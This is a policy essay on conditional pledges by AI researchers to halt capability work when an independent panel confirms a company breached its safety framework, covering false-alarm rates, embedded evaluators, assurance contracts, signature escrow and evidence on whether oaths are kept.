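### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good panel can raise many false alarms if real breaches are rare. Suppose, as an illustration, that signatories refer 20 suspicious events to a panel over several years, and that 2 of them are real breaches. The panel correctly identifies 80% of real breaches and wrongly flags 10% of harmless events. On average, it raises 1.6 true alarms (80% of 2) and 1.8 false ones (10% of 18), so more than half of the resulting stoppages would be over harmless events.

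If a second, equally accurate panel checks every alarm, it confirms 80% of the true alarms, leaving 1.28, and 10% of the false ones, leaving 0.18. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining alarms are real. But the two panels together miss an average of 0.72 of the 2 real breaches, up from 0.4 with one panel. Signatories who worry more about missed breaches could instead act when either panel raises an alarm. If both panels examined all 20 events, this rule would catch 1.92 of the 2 real breaches but produce 3.42 false alarms.

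These improvements depend on the panels making their mistakes independently. If both draw the same conclusions from the same misleading log, the second check changes nothing, leaving 1.6 true alarms and 1.8 false ones. If the second panel repeats only half of the first panel's false alarms, 0.9 remain, which is five times as many as with independent checks. The panels will probably share evidence, because the company holds most of it. A second panel should therefore interview different people, run its own tests, and not see the first panel's reasoning until it has reached its own view.

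I would accept some missed breaches to avoid most false alarms. After one mistaken stoppage, colleagues would be slower to join the next, and management would have a good argument against taking the pledge seriously. Someone who thinks a single missed breach could be catastrophic might reasonably accept more false alarms instead.

### Could embedded evaluators decide?

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September seem well placed to decide whether a breach has occurred, since they would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The two companies have kept that promise to different degrees.

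Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, was awkward. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

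Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

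Anthropic did much better in its next step. In mid-October, it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams. Under the terms reported in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), METR may publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

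OpenAI's version is weaker. On 16 November, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the access was nothing like an employee's:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
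- Transluce has six weeks, and cannot share results about internal-only models with the public.
- METR's first assessment covers a single large training run.
- Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

According to Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, OpenAI can in many cases also approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff the teams speak to. The studies are useful, and OpenAI describes them as a first phase. But according to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which signatories to a pledge would need to know.

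METR's team at Anthropic could come much closer to answering it. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, since a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave and Anthropic presumably could. If METR's findings could trigger a pledge, Anthropic would have a strong reason to narrow METR's access, and METR would have a reason to soften its wording so that it could stay. An evaluator might sensibly refuse the role because of these pressures.

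A separate panel could instead read METR's published reports and decide whether a breach had occurred. The evaluators could then keep reporting their findings without ordering anyone to stop work. However, the panel would rely on those reports, including any mistakes in them, so its ruling would not be an independent check on them.

### A model trigger clause

A clause for a single company might read as follows. The time limits are suggestions.

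> 1. The company must not release a model that meets the definition in Annex A, or train it further, until a tester listed in Annex B has published a finding that the model's safeguards work. Annex A copies the company's safety framework as it stood on the day of signing. Later edits by the company do not change the annex.
> 2. If the company announces that a model meets the definition, or that it cannot rule this out, it has 60 days to obtain the tester's finding. During that time it may train the model but not release it.
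> 3. If the company has made no such announcement, any ten signatories may ask the panel whether the company has broken clause 1. The panel must answer within 21 days. If the company withholds evidence that the panel requests, the panel may count this against the company.
> 4. If the panel finds a breach, a second panel with different members must gather its own evidence and confirm or reject the finding within 14 days.
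> 5. Signatories stop capability work on the day after the company breaks clause 2 or the second panel confirms a breach. They resume it after 30 days or when the tester publishes the finding, whichever comes first.

The 60-day allowance in clause 2 rewards a company for speaking up. Without it, OpenAI could have lost its researchers as soon as it made its candid statement of 7 August, and its lawyers would have advised it to say nothing next time. A company could abuse the allowance by training a dangerous model during that time, so signatories who fear internal use more than release may want a shorter period.

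The clause is slow when a company stays silent. If ten signatories had gone to the panel on 25 July, the second panel might not have ruled until 29 August, the day after OpenAI restarted its large training run. A shorter timetable would give the panels less time to obtain evidence, and their false alarms would probably rise well above the 10% in the example. The rule that counts withheld evidence against a company will also cause some false alarms, because a company may have an honest reason to keep a security flaw secret.

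Annex A uses the company's definition, including its vague words. If it had used OpenAI's, the panel would still have had to decide what "all severity levels" meant. The signatories could reduce this problem by attaching a few worked cases that state, for example, whether an event like the Hugging Face hack counts.

Finally, the clause applies to one model at a time. OpenAI deactivated the prototype that took part in the hack, so it would not have been releasing that model or training it further. A company could retire a model, train a similar one with the same methods, and make the signatories start again with a new referral.

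## How does a pledge that depends on others signing work?

A conditional pledge protects workers from having to stop work alone, because it binds nobody until it reaches its quota of signatures. But a worker may still prefer to let colleagues sign instead. Organisers therefore have to choose the quota carefully and keep the names safe while they wait for more signatures.

### Why a group can want something and still not do it

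The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that if a joint effort benefits everyone, including people who took no part, each person has a reason to let others do the work. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lists this temptation to free ride among the reasons people with a strong shared interest may fail to act together. An AI researcher who thinks a pause would make the world safer faces the same temptation, because she would benefit from the pause whether or not she stopped work herself.

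People may also hold back for a simpler reason, which is that they would lose by contributing if others did not. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) distinguishes this obstacle from free riding with the example of a town that must build a six-foot dike before a flood. A lower dike is useless. A resident who helps build a successful dike gets a payoff of 900, while one who stays home as the others build it gets 950. A resident who works when the others do not loses 100, and if nobody works, everyone gets nothing.

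The resident does better by staying at home whatever the others do, but he is free riding only if he expects them to build the dike. If he expects them to stay at home too, he just doesn't want to waste his effort. Tabarrok points out that even a town of people who would never knowingly free ride could flood, because they might not know that the others felt the same way. Something similar may happen at AI companies. About half of the early signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" were anonymous, so colleagues who agreed with each other could not always tell.

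### Granovetter's crowd

A group's behaviour can also depend on a single member. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she will. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. The person with threshold 2 then joins those two, and so on until all 100 people are rioting.

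Suppose the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical. For the same reason, a failed walkout at an AI company would be poor evidence that few of its staff wanted one.

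Granovetter suggested that strikes work similarly, because being one of only a few strikers is risky. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. A researcher whose visa depends on her job would presumably have a high threshold too.

Real groups may be less fragile than the example implies. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes acted a little before or after their thresholds were reached. A small amount of this randomness made outcomes much more predictable, since one person acting early can carry the group past a gap between thresholds. It could also start a cascade in a group that seemed to have too few people willing to go first. But a worker who acts early at a real company could lose her job before anyone follows.

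### What a quota fixes

With an assurance contract, nobody has to act before knowing whether enough others will join. In Tabarrok's town, the mayor asks everyone willing to help to meet at the town hall, and says work will begin only if enough people come to finish the dike in time. This way, nobody can waste effort on a dike that is too low. A conditional pledge is an assurance contract in which people contribute by stopping work.

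A quota would also have led everyone in Granovetter's second crowd to act, even though nobody was willing to go second. Suppose its members can sign a promise to act that binds them only once 50 people have signed. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or less can safely sign, because she will act only if at least 49 others do. Exactly 50 people have such thresholds, so the promise takes effect. The person with threshold 50 then joins them, followed by the person with threshold 51, and so on until all 100 have joined.

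This works if people join as soon as enough others have. A self-interested resident of Tabarrok's town would still rather stay at home and let his neighbours reach the quota. The mayor can prevent this by setting the quota at every resident, but then a single refusal floods the town. Even willing residents may all stay away because each expects somebody else to stay away. If the walk to the town hall is any trouble, a pessimist has even less reason to go. The equivalent for an AI worker is the risk that her employer finds out she has signed.

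### When is it worth signing?

A researcher who is deciding whether to sign can compare five quantities:

- **B** is the value she puts on the joint stoppage.
- **c** is what taking part would cost her.
- **r** is the cost of having signed, which she bears even if the pledge never takes effect.
- **p** is the chance that the pledge reaches its quota if she signs.
- **q** is the chance that her signature is decisive, meaning that the pledge would otherwise fall exactly one short.

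If she signs, she can expect p(B − c) − r. If she does not, the pledge still reaches its quota with probability p − q, and she gets the benefit for nothing, so she can expect (p − q)B. Signing is better when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to:

**qB > pc + r**

This is Tabarrok's condition for accepting an assurance contract, with the cost r added and no payment to signatories if the contract fails.

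Suppose a worker values the stoppage at $2,000,000. Taking part would cost her $150,000, and signing would cost her $5,000 whether or not the pledge reaches its quota. She thinks the pledge has a 30% chance of reaching its quota if she signs, and a 5% chance that it reaches the quota only because she signs. Her expected benefit from signing, qB, is then $100,000 and her expected cost, pc + r, is $50,000, so she signs. If the chance that her signature is decisive is only 1%, qB falls to $20,000 and she does not sign, even though she values the stoppage at about 13 times what taking part would cost her.

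The choice of quota strongly affects q. Tabarrok found that the best quota for the person offering his contract is close to the number of people expected to accept, because each of them is then most likely to be decisive. For example, suppose that 300 researchers could sign and that each of the others has an independent 50% chance of doing so. With the same values for B, c and r, the researcher's decision depends on the quota as follows:

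| Quota | Chance of being decisive (q) | Chance of reaching the quota (p) | qB | pc + r | Does she sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | About 0.01% | Almost 100% | Under $200 | About $155,000 | No |
| 150 | 4.6% | 55% | About $92,000 | About $87,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| 180 | About 0.01% | 0.04% | Under $300 | About $5,100 | No |

A worker deciding whether to sign expects her colleagues to reach a quota of 120 signatures without her. If the quota is 180, she would be taking a risk for a pledge that will almost certainly fail.

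In practice she would not know the signing rate so precisely. If she thought every number of other signatories from 0 to 299 was equally likely, her chance of being decisive would be 1 in 300, even with a quota of 150. She would then be comparing about $6,700 with about $80,500. Organisers can improve these odds by telling people how much support the pledge already has.

The rule leaves out some motives. A researcher who would be ashamed to let her colleagues take the risk for her may sign even when the calculation comes out against it. One who thinks a stoppage might prevent a catastrophe could reasonably set B far above $2,000,000. But if she thinks a stoppage would only help a less careful rival, B is zero or negative, and she will not sign at any quota.

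Tabarrok's solution to free riding is that if the contract fails, the people who signed it are paid. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who would pay $80 towards something worth $100 to him. He gains $20 if others donate too and collects a bonus if they do not. The article says that an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that such contracts increased the provision of public goods. *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets* also reports laboratory evidence that such payments make success more likely.

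A bonus paid to signers if the pledge fails would be awkward to add to a safety pledge. The researcher with a 1% chance of being decisive would need another $30,000 in expected value to want to sign. She would collect the bonus only in the 70% of cases where the pledge fails, so it would have to be about $43,000. If 140 people signed and the quota was 150, a sponsor would owe them $6 million in total. The payments could reveal who had signed, and some people would sign hoping that the pledge failed. Laboratory experiments are also weak evidence of how people behave when their careers are at risk.

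### The May 2026 proposal

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the idea of an assurance contract to AI companies. The inspiration was a moratorium on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. The synthetic biologists who pioneered this work voluntarily halted it because they could not rule out a catastrophe or be sure of controlling the result. Stopping may have been easier for them than it would be for AI researchers, since a biologist who gives up one line of research can presumably move to another.

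Each signatory would agree to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. The promise would take effect only if at least N employees "from each of the frontier AI labs internationally" signed the same statement. The author tentatively lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The proposal begins with a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. A 2023 survey found that 73% of respondents felt substantial or extreme concern about bioweapons made with the help of AI, but it did not ask what they would do about it. The author thinks the new survey would need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a partner such as a university. The board would want to know how the organisers planned to protect respondents, a problem the author had not solved.

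If enough people seemed willing, the organisers would build a secure website. Employees would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would publish the names only if the pledge reached its quota at every company. Until then, it would show a count for each company under a label, such as 27 at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B", so signatories could see how close the pledge was to its quotas and make plans. They could also revoke their pledges if their circumstances changed, and would be expected to do so if they left the company.

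The author argues that the project would be useful even if it failed. If a survey found no acceptable pledge, safety organisations would learn which barriers to work on. The result would also weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself, because it would show that researchers were reluctant to act. But a government might instead take that reluctance as a sign that the researchers were not very worried.

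A commenter objected that a year-long pause would need people at xAI to take part, because he estimated that the developers he distrusted were only two to five months behind the leaders. He also wanted signatories to promise to do safety work, preferably on making models' reasoning easier to inspect. The author agreed that second-tier developers were close behind and that researchers' influence might be fading, but replied that companies were still generally thought to need their researchers. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it on.

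### The cost of requiring every company

A pledge that needs all seven companies is much harder to bring into force than one that needs a few. If each company independently has a 70% chance of reaching its quota, all seven would succeed only 8% of the time, while three companies would all succeed 34% of the time. The author expects Chinese researchers to face greater government scrutiny and possible consequences beyond losing their jobs. If that cut the chance at Alibaba and DeepSeek to 20% each, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time.

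These chances are not really independent. A frightening accident could bring in signatures everywhere at once, and a dismissal at one company could scare staff at the others. This dependence makes it more likely that all seven succeed together, but the chance of that can never be higher than the chance at the least willing company.

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition gives some idea of which companies would miss a quota. When it had 1,134 signatures, 1,116 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. If it had been a pledge that needed 100 signatures from each of these companies and from xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, Meta would have fallen short with 62, and the last three could have had at most 18 in total. A pledge to stop work would probably attract fewer people.

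One way round this is to require any five of the seven companies. If the chance at each company is 70%, that succeeds 65% of the time. But the two missing companies could use the stoppage to catch up, and they may be the ones whose restraint the signatories most wanted.

### Adding a breach trigger

The proposal has a quota but no breach trigger. To add one, the pledge has to separate the event that makes it binding from the event that makes people stop work. A version for one company could say:

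> 1. This pledge takes effect when 150 current employees have signed it. Until then it binds nobody.
> 2. While it is in effect, signatories stop capability work if the panel confirms that the company has crossed the red line.
> 3. If fewer than 150 signatories still work at the company, the pledge is suspended until enough others sign.

Employees no longer have to wait for every rival to join, because a company that respects the red line keeps its researchers. On the assumption above, the pledge then has a 70% chance of taking effect at each company, so on average about five of the seven companies would have a pledge in force. The red line could still put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals had no such pledge, so organisers would have good reason to recruit at several companies.

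A breach trigger also makes signing cheaper. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will cross the line once the pledge is in force. Her expected cost of stopping work falls from $45,000 to $9,000, and the $5,000 cost of having signed brings the total to $14,000. With a 1% chance of being decisive, she should sign if having the pledge in force is worth more than $1.4 million to her. The figure would be $5 million for a pledge that stops work as soon as it reaches its quota. She may well value an immediate pause more than a pledge that never leads to a stoppage, although such a pledge could still do a lot of good by deterring the company.

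### Holding names in escrow

Somebody has to keep the names secret until the pledge reaches its quota. An information escrow does this by holding sensitive information and releasing it only when a set condition is met. Ayres and Unkovic developed the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012), mainly for complaints of sexual harassment. A victim could deposit a complaint and ask the escrow to pass it on only if someone else accused the same person. She would not have to be the first to complain publicly, when the accused could most easily attack her credibility.

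Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where professors harassed between one and four students. The escrow raised the average chance that a harasser would face investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. For a professor who harassed only one student, it lowered the chance from 10% to 9.5%, because some victims who would have complained openly instead put a complaint in escrow, where no other complaint matched it. The inputs were informal guesses by professors and students, so we can't infer much about real universities from the size of the improvement. A pledge could have a similar drawback if a researcher who would have spoken out feels that she has done enough by signing in secret.

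Organisers also have to decide whether everyone should share one quota. Ayres and Unkovic consider letting each depositor choose her own minimum. In their example, five people in turn ask for at least 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4 complaints. Nothing is released after the first four deposits. One depositor needed only two complaints, but too few of the others accept a group that small. The fifth deposit completes a group of four that satisfies everyone except the person who asked for 99.

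If each signer set their own condition, organisers would not have to guess the right quota. But Ayres and Unkovic tentatively prefer a single number, because people might not understand why nothing happened when their own condition seemed to be met. A pledge that takes effect at 150 names is also much easier for employees to remember and to explain to an employer.

They advise against telling the accused about unmatched complaints, in case he retaliates. The May 2026 proposal publishes its running counts, which could help people decide to sign but may also reveal who has. If the count for a small company rises from 11 to 12 the day after a meeting, a manager may guess who signed. The site could reduce this risk by updating monthly and showing only whether a company has passed 50, 100 or 150 names.

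The escrow operator should be independent of the employer. Ayres and Unkovic recommend that the operator establish in advance that the employer has no claim to anything people deposit. An evaluator such as METR would be a poor choice because it needs the companies' cooperation to do its work.

### Checking signatures without exposing people

The escrow has to confirm that each signatory works at the company. Ayres and Unkovic suggest asking depositors to show they have access to a university email account. At an AI company, the equivalent check would send a message through the employer's own systems. The May 2026 proposal expresses doubt that any way of checking a work email address is free of risk.

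Organisers of earlier statements have used other checks:

- The Future of Life Institute marks a signature as verified if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to the person's public declaration of having signed. All published signatures also go through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its vetting team.
- Tech workers checked signatures for the 2016 Never Again pledge themselves, according to the Never Again pledge's *About the pledge organizers*. More than 50 people worked on the project, including its writers and software developers.
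- The organisers who confirmed employment for "We Will Not Be Divided" came from outside the companies. Engadget reported that they said they had no affiliation with any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

Direct contact is probably the best of these for a secret pledge, since a public declaration defeats the purpose. A signatory could use her own phone to show a staff badge or payslip on a video call, and the checker would not need to keep a copy. "We Will Not Be Divided" shows that outsiders can check several hundred people and keep many of their names private, but the names on a pledge might have to stay private for years.

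Two organisations could also divide the work. The first would confirm that a person is an employee and give her a single-use code. She would then send the code and her encrypted name to the second, which would hold the list. If reading the names required keys from three of five trustees, a thief who copied the list would not learn who had signed. The first organisation would still know who had asked for a code, so it should delete its records and encourage undecided employees to ask for codes too.

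### Fake signatures, leaks and old pledges

Fake signatures could make people stop work with less support than they had asked for. If 20 of the 150 names were false, only 130 people would stop. A manager might add the last few names himself to make the escrow publish the rest. Ayres and Unkovic would let an escrow reject deposits that appear to be made in bad faith, and would keep its checking methods secret. Neither precaution would stop a real employee from signing on management's behalf. The escrow can limit the damage by publishing all the names at the same time, so that an informer learns nothing before everyone else.

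A leak would expose signers before enough others had joined to protect them. In the earlier example, the $5,000 cost of having signed could represent a 2% chance of a leak that would cost the researcher $250,000. If the chance of a leak were 25%, that $5,000 would rise to $62,500. Even with a 5% chance of being decisive, she would then face an expected cost of $107,500 for an expected benefit of $100,000, so she should not sign.

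Pledges also go out of date as people leave. If 15% of signatories left each year and nobody replaced them, a list of 150 would fall to about 108 after two years. Annual renewal would keep the count accurate and give people a regular chance to withdraw.

It is less clear whether people should be able to withdraw between renewals. Ayres and Unkovic slightly prefer to lock deposits for a year or two, so that nobody can make one just to find out whether others have. A long lock would probably put off some employees, who might change jobs or come to think the red line was wrong. A reasonable compromise is to let people withdraw freely until the pledge takes effect and then bind them until the next renewal.

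Before publishing any names, the escrow could ask every signatory to confirm that she still works at the company and still agrees, and count only those who reply. This would remove most outdated signatures and some fake ones, but it would also give nervous people an easy chance to withdraw just before the pledge took effect. If a fifth of signatories did not reply, organisers would need about 190 names to end up with 150.

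## Do people keep oaths and pledges, and can a pledge be enforced?

A pledge can reach its quota of signatures and still fail if the signatories keep working when the trigger condition is met. Professions have long tried to hold people to their promises, through methods ranging from ceremonies to disciplinary tribunals. In experiments, oaths improve behaviour a little when keeping them requires little sacrifice. Those experiments provide much less evidence about promises that could lead to someone losing a job. Most signatories of one conditional pledge that required a large sacrifice did not keep it.

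### What stands behind a professional oath

Many new doctors swear a version of the Hippocratic oath, promising to act for the good of their patients. A doctor who breaks that promise may lose her licence, but the medical regulator will revoke it because she broke the regulator's rules, which apply to her whether or not she swore the oath. She takes those rules seriously because she cannot legally practise without a licence.

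Canadian engineers have a solemn ceremony with no sanctions of its own. New engineers accept an obligation to do good work and receive an iron ring to wear on their working hand. The ceremony's organisers cannot stop anyone from practising, but provincial regulators can, under separate codes.

The Dutch bankers' oath is backed by an independent disciplinary scheme. Since 2015, everyone who works at a bank in the Netherlands has had to swear or promise to act ethically and with care, to balance the interests of everyone the bank affects, and to make the customer's interests central. Herregodts, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers*, explain that lawmakers wanted to restore public trust after the financial crisis. The law requires banks to place their staff under the disciplinary scheme, which is run by a foundation called Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken.

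Customers and colleagues can report a banker to the foundation for up to five years after a breach. According to the Dutch Banking Association (NVB), a complaint must name an employee, not a bank or department. The foundation's director can dismiss the report, offer a settlement or bring the case before a disciplinary committee. If the committee punishes the banker, her name stays for three years in a register that every participating bank can check (NVB, *Tussen eed en tucht*, 2021).

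The system started slowly. Members of the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked why the committee had made no rulings in its first year, and whether the foundation had rejected 43 of 57 complaints (Tweede Kamer, 2016). Six years later, MPs asked about a report that the foundation had reluctantly dropped an inquiry into whether the former head of the bank ING had broken the oath (Tweede Kamer, 2022). In reply to related questions, the finance minister said that refusing to cooperate could itself be grounds for a disciplinary charge, but that investigators still needed the banks' help. A panel set up by AI workers would need the same help from their employer, but would have no law to support it.

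### Oaths for scientists and AI researchers

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the US programme to build an atomic bomb, once he believed that Germany would not build one. In his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, he suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists, which he thought would be particularly valuable for those starting their careers. Scientists don't need a licence to do research, so enforcement would depend mostly on their own consciences and their colleagues' opinions of them. The Manhattan Project continued after Rotblat left, which shows how little one person's refusal may achieve.

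In 2018 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, adapted the Hippocratic oath for people who build AI. William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years. His *Principles for the AGI Race* advises people to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop racing to build more capable AI, and to plan how they would stop. He thinks the safest default is to leave if they can no longer uphold their principles where they work.

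He followed this advice himself, but his account also gives a good reason not to rely on it. When OpenAI was drafting its safety framework, Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release the most dangerous models unless the company could reduce the risk. OpenAI made that commitment, but Saunders writes that many or all of the people who spoke up in that discussion have since left. If conscientious employees follow an oath to resign, the company gradually loses the people most likely to hold it to its promises.

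Critics can also object that an oath makes individuals answer for management's decisions. Dutch MPs raised this problem with the bankers' oath. The finance minister refused to extend the disciplinary system to banks as organisations, arguing in answers published by the Tweede Kamer that regulators and civil courts could already deal with them. An AI researcher who swears to put safety first has no such backup if no regulator is willing to act. A collective pledge addresses this objection better because the signatories direct their action at the company.

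Staff may also resent an oath that someone else wrote. In a 2012 Dutch union survey, 85% of respondents saw no point in a bankers' oath. Two researchers who later interviewed 800 bankers found that the bankers knew little about the oath and mostly opposed it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). The Dutch central bank (DNB) reported in *Uitkomsten onderzoek beroepseed* that banks almost never used the oath explicitly to guide behaviour after the ceremony. Workers who write and sign their own pledge will probably care about it more, but they could forget it just as easily.

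### Do oaths make people more honest?

*I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on oaths, a tax game with 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned a little money by sorting numbers, then reported how much they had earned. The researchers took 35% of the reported amount as a tax for the Red Cross, so anyone who under-reported kept more. Most participants first took one of 21 honesty oaths, while a control group of 953 took none.

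People in the control group reported 82.3% of their income on average, and people who took an oath reported 86.2%, a small difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.09). Ten of the 21 oaths worked significantly better than no oath. With the most effective oath, a promise to report final income from the sorting task honestly, the share of people who cheated fell from 31.3% to 18.5%. Neither an oath sworn "upon my honor" nor one about earning the trust of fellow citizens had a clear effect.

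The evidence that a pledge should name the exact behaviour it asks for is weaker than it looks. None of the more elaborate oaths did significantly better than the plainest one once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Naming the behaviour is still sensible, and Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, recommends it in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*.

The timing of the oath mattered slightly. People who swore just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, compared with 85.0% for those who swore before they started sorting numbers. If an oath weakens during a single online task, a pledge that may go unused for two years could weaken more. Annual renewal would help with this too, and signatories could repeat the pledge on the day a panel confirms a breach.

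An oath may also work better if people have to admit what they are doing. In *Truth-telling under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) had 240 people each see a die roll and tell a partner the number. They did this four times, with different rewards for lying. The researchers offered half of them a truth-telling oath beforehand, and almost all of them signed it. Half of the participants also got instructions that called a false message a lie.

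When the instructions used the word "lie", the oath cut false messages from 25.4% to 17.1%, and the number of people who never lied rose from 14 out of 60 to 32 out of 60. When the instructions used neutral language, false messages fell only from 34.2% to 30.4%, which could easily be chance. People who lied under oath in the neutral version took a median of 37 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for liars who had not taken an oath, so they seem to have noticed that lying conflicted with their oath.

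Management at an AI company will rarely call its own conduct a breach. It is more likely to describe a difficult judgement, and a signatory who wants to keep working can accept that description without feeling that she has broken her word. A panel's formal ruling would make this harder, for much the same reason that the word "lie" did in the experiment.

Other studies found effects of varying size. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, which used a similar game, an oath reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, although the evidence for the overall drop was borderline (p = 0.070 on a one-sided test). *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small reduction in dishonesty across several experiments (d = −0.13). It also reports that an oath made people less honest in one experiment, and that a commitment to another person had no effect on dishonesty. The last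 result is mildly discouraging for a collective pledge, which relies on people feeling bound to their colleagues, but cheating in a game is very different from letting down a friend who has stopped work.

### The bankers' oath in practice

The best field evidence comes from *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022), for which trained actors visited 201 Dutch bank branches and asked for an €8,000 car loan while mentioning that they had €12,000 in savings. Such a customer would generally do better to use the savings, but the bank would earn more from the loan. In a third of the visits, the actor first said he had heard about the bankers' oath and asked what it was for.

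Without this question, 46.3% of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings, compared with 29.9% after it. In another third of the visits, the actor asked how the bank protected its customers' interests but did not mention the oath, and 35.8% of advisers favoured the loan. That share was not significantly different from the 46.3% in the first group. Mentioning the oath may therefore have done more than remind advisers about customers in general.

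All the advisers had already taken the oath, so the study tested only the effect of a reminder and cannot show whether the oath itself makes Dutch bankers behave better. Almost half of the unreminded advisers pushed the loan despite their oath. Reminded advisers might also have behaved better because a customer who knew about the oath seemed more likely to complain. Still, a drop of 16 percentage points from one question is impressive, and pledge organisers could copy the method at almost no cost by sending signatories the words they signed when a possible breach occurs.

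### From small lies to giving up a job

None of these people had to give up much to keep their word. Zickfeld and colleagues' totals imply that the average participant owed less than 25 pence in tax. The Dutch advisers could not lawfully earn commission on the loan, although selling it might have helped them meet their targets. The researcher in the earlier example would lose $150,000 by joining a stoppage. We can learn almost nothing about how many people would give up that much from an oath that persuades a few more in a hundred to pay 25 pence.

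Breaking the pledge is also easier to justify to oneself than misreporting income. A participant who reports half her income knows that she is lying, but a signatory who keeps working can tell herself, perhaps correctly, that the panel made a mistake or that her project doesn't really count as capability work.

However, the tax game was anonymous, while co-workers would notice whether a signatory joined a stoppage. Zickfeld and colleagues suspect that appeals to a person's reputation would work better in public, so the experiments could understate how many people would keep a pledge. The results support putting a clear promise in writing and reminding people of it, but they are a poor basis for estimating turnout.

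### The Free State Project

The Free State Project is a better guide to turnout because its conditional pledge asked people to change their lives. It asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire, where they hoped to shrink the state's government. Like the assurance contracts described earlier, the pledge bound nobody until 20,000 people had made it. They would then have five years to move.

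The project reached its quota in February 2016. By the end of the five years, the organisers had counted several thousand movers, so most of the 20,000 who pledged had not come. Some of the movers had arrived before the quota was reached, and a few would presumably have moved to New Hampshire anyway.

Signing the pledge to move to New Hampshire took almost no effort, and nobody could penalise a signatory who stayed at home. The list had also taken well over a decade to fill, so many early signatories must have married, changed jobs or lost interest by 2016. A safety pledge should do somewhat better, because it asks for only 30 days, while a household move is usually meant to last. But a researcher who stops work may anger her employer, whereas employers weren't trying to stop people from moving to New Hampshire.

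If a third of signatories kept their word, a pledge with a quota of 150 would produce a stoppage of 50 people, and organisers who wanted 150 people to stop work would need 450 signatures. The quota guarantees only the number of signatures, even to someone who signed because she was promised that 149 others would stop work with her.

### Contracts and union fines

Signatories could make the pledge a contract with one another and ask a court to enforce it. Courts in the US and England rarely order anyone to perform personal services, because a judge cannot easily supervise the quality of someone's work and making a person work against her will comes close to forced labour. Signatories enforcing a pledge would instead be asking the judge to forbid a colleague from doing the job she is employed to do. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most contracts that restrain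 people from practising a lawful profession, and a judge might well apply that rule to a pledge.

The signatories could sue for money instead, but they would have to show what they lost when one colleague went back to work. They could avoid this by agreeing on a sum in advance, though courts generally refuse to enforce such a sum if it looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A lawsuit could easily cost more than it recovered, and the employer's lawyers would learn a lot about how the group organised itself. Many employees would want legal advice before signing such a contract, and a lawyer would probably advise them not to sign.

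Unions have a stronger legal position. In *NLRB v. Allis-Chalmers* (1967), the US Supreme Court allowed a union to fine members who had worked during its strikes, and to sue in state court those who did not pay. The fines ranged from $20 to $100, or very roughly $200 to $1,000 in today's money. The union enforces the fines and can use members' dues to cover the expense.

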